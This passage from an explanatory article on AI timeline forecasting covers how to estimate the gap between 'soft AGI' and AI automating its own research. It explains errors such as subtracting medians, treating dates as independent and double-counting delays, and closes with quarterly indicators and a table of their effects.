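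| 5 | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| Median | 12 | 19 | −1 |

The median gap is minus one month, and RSI comes first in three of the five draws. Subtracting the median dates gives plus seven months instead, because it combines the soft AGI date from draw 3 with the RSI date from draw 2, and no draw contains both.

Subtracting one average date from the other gives the average gap. Here the averages are 14.4 and 18.2 months, so the average gap is 3.8 months. But real forecasts are so lopsided that a few very late dates can dominate an average. According to Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead's median for the Automated Coder in August was January 2029, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come before January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after January 2050.

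Another error is to treat the two dates as independent. If we pair every soft AGI date in the table with every RSI date, the gap is longer than a year in 10 of the 25 combinations, although it never is in the original draws. The chance that soft AGI comes first also rises from 40% to 56%. Some of the new combinations make little sense. In one, AI takes over research in month 4 but doesn't master office work until month 30, even though both dates depend on the same models, chips and researchers.

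The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) shows how strong such links can be. AI's improvement of its own research was at least as explosive as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all simulated runs, and in 35% of the runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure this link was right, because a later start would leave more time for chips to accumulate, which could make the progress that follows extremely fast. A forecaster who agrees with him should still link the dates, but differently.

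The safest approach is to take both dates from the same simulation run. When Halstead adjusted the model's results in August, he or she reweighted complete runs rather than moving one milestone at a time, so most of the link between the dates remained. In a quarter of the runs, Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, in case research contained slow steps that nobody had thought of.

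Forecasting the gap directly can also help. On the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2025, 332 people forecast how many months would pass between a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median was 32.8 months, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 9 months to over 11 years. The median was about ten months shorter for a related question, listed with casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions. These forecasts are too old to use now and concern a different gap, but they show how much the result depends on the wording.

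A forecaster who combines inputs from different people can easily count a delay twice. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a forecaster who starts from them should add a delay for safeguards, but one who starts from a forecast that already allows for politics should not. In case three, the delay from release rules can also be counted twice. If the three-year adoption lag starts when AI becomes able to do the work, it already includes any months that employers spend waiting for permission to buy it.

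Definitions can also change partway through a calculation. Zvi points out that people who discuss "timelines" may mean when AI gains some ability, affects the physical world or takes over research. The difference between cases one and three shows how large the resulting error can be.

The measuring scale can change too. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier, partly because METR had introduced a new version of its time-horizon test with a faster trend. When this happens, a forecaster should recalculate the old estimate on the new scale before deciding how much AI itself has changed.

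### What to check each quarter

If AI progress starts at 1.7 times the old pace and its speed doubles every year, AI should gain about 7 ECI points in the first three months, compared with just under 4 at the old pace. A couple of quarters should therefore be enough to show whether progress has sped up, but not whether it is still speeding up, because a constant 1.7 times the old pace would give 6.4 points in the first quarter, too close to 7 to tell apart. After a year, the gain would be about 26 points at the constant speed and 37 at the doubling speed.

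The forecaster should use the same version of the index each time. Todd thinks Anthropic's version probably contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If Anthropic's version rose much faster than Epoch AI's, that could mean AI is improving faster at research skills than at everything else.

Todd also watches the price of renting chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent at the time. Todd reasons that AI able to do office work could push that price towards a typical white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. Rising rental prices would suggest that soft AGI is getting closer and that experiments are becoming more expensive.

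Revenue is less clear evidence, but Lifland and colleagues found that a leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If scores keep rising but revenue doesn't, the new abilities may be of little use for office work.

Evidence about the laboratories themselves is harder to get. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They think outsiders could start by estimating how many researchers each company employs and how it divides its compute. They want companies to record how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to chips rather than people. No single measure tracks automation perfectly, so they recommend using several together.

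Each observation should change one input, and the forecaster can then recalculate the gap. "Up" means the gap becomes more positive or less negative, and "down" means the reverse.

| Observation | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| New models gain ECI points faster than expected | Towards zero, whichever threshold comes first |
| AI's results on private office tasks improve faster than its coding scores | Up |
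| An AI does an ordinary office job for several months with little help | Up |
| AI chooses large experiments as well as senior researchers do | Down |
| A laboratory cuts its research staff without slowing down | Down |
| Chip rents rise and laboratories use a smaller share of their chips for experiments | Up |
| A new rule delays internal use of models for research | Up |
| A government holds back releases | Down, if soft AGI means what employers can buy |
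| Employers hand whole jobs over to AI sooner than expected | Up, if soft AGI means jobs replaced; otherwise little change |
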